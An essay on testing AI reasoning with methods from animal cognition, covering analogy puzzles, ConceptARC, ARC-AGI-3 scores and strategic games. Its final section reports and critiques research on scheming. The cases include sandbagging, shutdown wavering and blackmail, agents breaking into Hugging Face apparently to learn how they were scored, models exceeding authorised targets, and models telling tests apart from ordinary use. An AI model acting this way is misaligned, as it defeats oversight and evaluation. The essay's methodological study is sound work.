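Other parts of testing are easier with AI models than with animals. An animal learns during a test, which is why experimenters are so careful with unrewarded trials. A researcher can ask a model each question in a new conversation, so it can't learn from the previous one, and can repeat this thousands of times. If the developer has released the model, the researcher can also record what happens inside it.

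### Analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 did about as well as people, or better, on four sets of analogies. One set used strings of letters. For example, if abc changes to abd, pqrs should change to pqrt.

Damian Hodel and Jevin West thought GPT-3 might be reciting its training data, so in *Response* (2023) they gave GPT-3 and people less familiar versions of the problems, some with an altered alphabet. Martha Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using alphabets with some letters out of order and alphabets made of symbols.

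Suppose a puzzle uses an alphabet with d and m swapped, so that d comes between l and n. The string jkl should then change to jkd. An answer of jkm suggests that the solver relied on the ordinary alphabet. People did about as well with the new alphabets as with the usual one, but the models did substantially worse.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers another explanation, which is that the altered puzzles require counting through an unfamiliar list, and these models did that badly. GPT-4 reached roughly human level when it could run code to count, so it probably could form analogies. But people managed without running code, so GPT-4's unaided ability was more closely tied to the familiar alphabet than theirs. Newer models may well do better.

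### Right answers from unintended rules

Altering the alphabet exposes a narrow rule only when the solver makes a mistake. Beger, Yi and colleagues also checked right answers, by asking for the rule behind them (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025). They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles, each designed around a simple idea such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to make the same change to a new grid.

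The models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read the grids as digits, while the people, from an earlier study, saw pictures. The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand. The last four columns of the table give percentages of each solver's right answers.

| | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
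|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Mitchell sums this up as about 70% for the models and about 90% for people. The figure for people leaves out the rules that nobody could classify. Depending on how many of those were the intended rule, the true share could be anywhere from 74% to 93%. People probably used the intended rule more often than the models, but we can't tell from the study how much more often.

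In one puzzle, numbers stand for colours and the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest numbers, sort them, and return the second smallest. If the row is 2, 4, 7, both rules give 4. If it is 4, 2, 7, the middle colour is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 4. Its answer also depends on how the designers numbered the colours. Claude's rule fitted the examples, so it wasn't exactly a mistake, but anyone who concluded from the right answer that Claude had grasped "middle" would predict its next answer wrongly. The pigeon that chose the larger disc by resemblance had the same kind of success.

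In a preliminary test of a later model, GPT-5.2, the researchers replaced the digits in similar puzzles with symbols such as & and #, and changed nothing else. The model's accuracy fell substantially. Scores can also understate how well a model grasps a rule. When o3 was given the puzzles as images, it got only 29% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. The models often misjudged the size of a grid, an error unrelated to grasping the rule.

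### Does a model use the rule it states?

A model's stated rule is useful evidence only if it is related to the model's answer. In the versions with digits, the rule matched the model's output grid in 92% to 98% of the cases that Beger and colleagues could check, including cases where the grid was wrong. Those cases matter most, because if a model states an odd rule and then makes exactly the mistake that rule predicts, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

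The model could still have found the answer some other way and then written a rule to fit it, as people do when they justify a choice made on a whim. In another experiment, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The hint often changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning frequently didn't mention it.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether a model that has found a rule can use it for something else. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models 400 older grid puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write a program for the rule, pick out examples that broke it, make a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an "after" grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program and then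 gave an answer that contradicted it.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a solver with an independent 85% chance of passing each of five tests would pass them all only 44% of the time. Each test also took place in a new conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its program. More importantly, no group of people took the five tests, so we can't tell how much of the inconsistency is ordinary carelessness.

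In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested a single use of each rule, but on ten new grids. They wrote 1,600 new puzzles, so no model could have seen them before. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the publicly released models they tested, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. This suggests a poor grasp of the rules, but occasional slips could explain some of the gap, since a solver that knew every rule but miscopied one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

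The researchers also compared the patterns of activity that different puzzles produced inside the model. Puzzles requiring the same operation, such as moving or recolouring something, tended to produce similar patterns. In 73% of comparisons, a puzzle's pattern was closer to that of a puzzle with the same operation than to that of a puzzle with a different one, where chance would give 50%. Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered this only to 72%. The model's activity therefore reflects something general that different-looking puzzles share. Nobody knows whether the model uses this to find the answer, because nobody has yet changed the pattern to see whether the answer changes too.

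### Playing against an opponent that adapts

Animal researchers try to separate reading minds from reading behaviour. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study of language models, in which people and models played two simple games. In one, they played a worker who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The other was a version of rock-paper-scissors, in which the models chose between meaningless letters in case familiar words biased them.

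The researchers then asked which strategy best explained each player's sequence of choices in the first game. A player might repeat whatever has worked, predict the employer's next choice from its past ones, or also consider how the player's own choices will affect what the employer does next. The third strategy best explained people's choices. GPT-5 earned about as much as people in that game and outperformed them in rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted its depth of reasoning to more sophisticated opponents.

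The rival strategies lead to different choices, as they did for the chimpanzees that weighed clues, but the opponent was a computer program with no beliefs to read. A player could do well by predicting how the program reacts to past moves, as a behaviour-reader does. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-5 can model an adapting opponent, but it does not solve the logical problem.

### New games without instructions

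The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 so that remembering old tests would help as little as possible. It consists of small games on a coloured grid. The player gets a few controls but no instructions or stated goal, and has to work out what the controls do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided resemblance to existing video games and checked that a million random moves would not win any level after the first.

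Players score higher when they need fewer actions. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) gives the formula as (H/A)², where H is the number of actions people took and A is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. People could solve every game, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the leading AI systems scored under 1% in March 2026.

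By September that had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which lets a model carry its own notes forward. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) reports that it scored 99.9% with OpenAI's setup. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for the next version.

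| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

A link between one cue and one response could not produce these scores. The model works out how an unfamiliar game works and uses that on levels it hasn't seen, which meets the definition of understanding used here, at least for the rules of these games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's observation that Astra writes itself a compact description of each game, including details such as which control does what. An experimenter could test whether these notes guide its play by swapping two controls in them. If Astra then pressed the wrong control, that would be better evidence that it uses the notes than an explanation it gave afterwards.

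Marcus asks how robust the ability is, and we can't tell from the games alone. The foundation believes that developers had already trained their models, deliberately or not, on many puzzles resembling its two earlier tests. If something similar happened with games, Astra's understanding, like that of Harlow's monkeys, may be limited to one kind of problem. The choice of games also matters. *Explore Before You Solve* found that a player could get through all 25 published games without exploring intelligently, but Astra's 62.7% came from games the foundation had held back.

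The gap of about 30 points between setups may exist because the standard setup hides an ability, as a single peck hid the pigeons' ability to match. Or the adapted setup may do part of the task for the model, for instance by organising information the model would otherwise have to organise. Giving the adapted setup to a much weaker model would help to decide between these explanations. If that model also did very well, the setup would account for much of the result. Either way, each score measures a model together with its setup, and even the lower score is more than 70 times the best score of any leading system in March.

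### Signing apes and scheming models

Some AI safety researchers study "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this for a new compound word. Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. He found that trainers were prompting the signs without knowing it, much as questioners had prompted Clever Hans.

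Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the research on scheming. It relies on anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as though they had human intentions. In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The model could have been hiding its abilities, but it equally could have been following instructions. When a model wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down, Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving it an equally contradictory request about which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the shutdown scenario only made an ordinary response to contradictory instructions look alarming.

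A safety researcher could reply that the two fields need different evidence. One "water bird" among thousands of signs proves little about language, whereas one case of blackmail shows that a model can do something harmful, whatever the cause. That is a good reason to publish single cases, but we can't infer from them how often the behaviour will occur outside the invented story, because that depends on what caused it.

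Some evidence now comes from real events rather than invented stories. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR reported that about 700 agents had joined in, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. Researchers could use outcome devaluation to examine that motive by telling similar agents, in a sealed copy of the task, that the scoring no longer mattered. Agents that wanted a better score should then stop looking for the scoring method, while agents with a trained habit of looking for it should continue.

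OpenAI has since built a test of whether models overstep their limits when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Summerfield and colleagues asked for rates like these in place of anecdotes. They also describe an experiment in which models could tell transcripts of evaluations from ordinary conversations more often than chance. They object to calling this awareness, and they may be right, but even without awareness a model could behave well only when the cues of a test are present. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove those cues and see whether the good behaviour remained.
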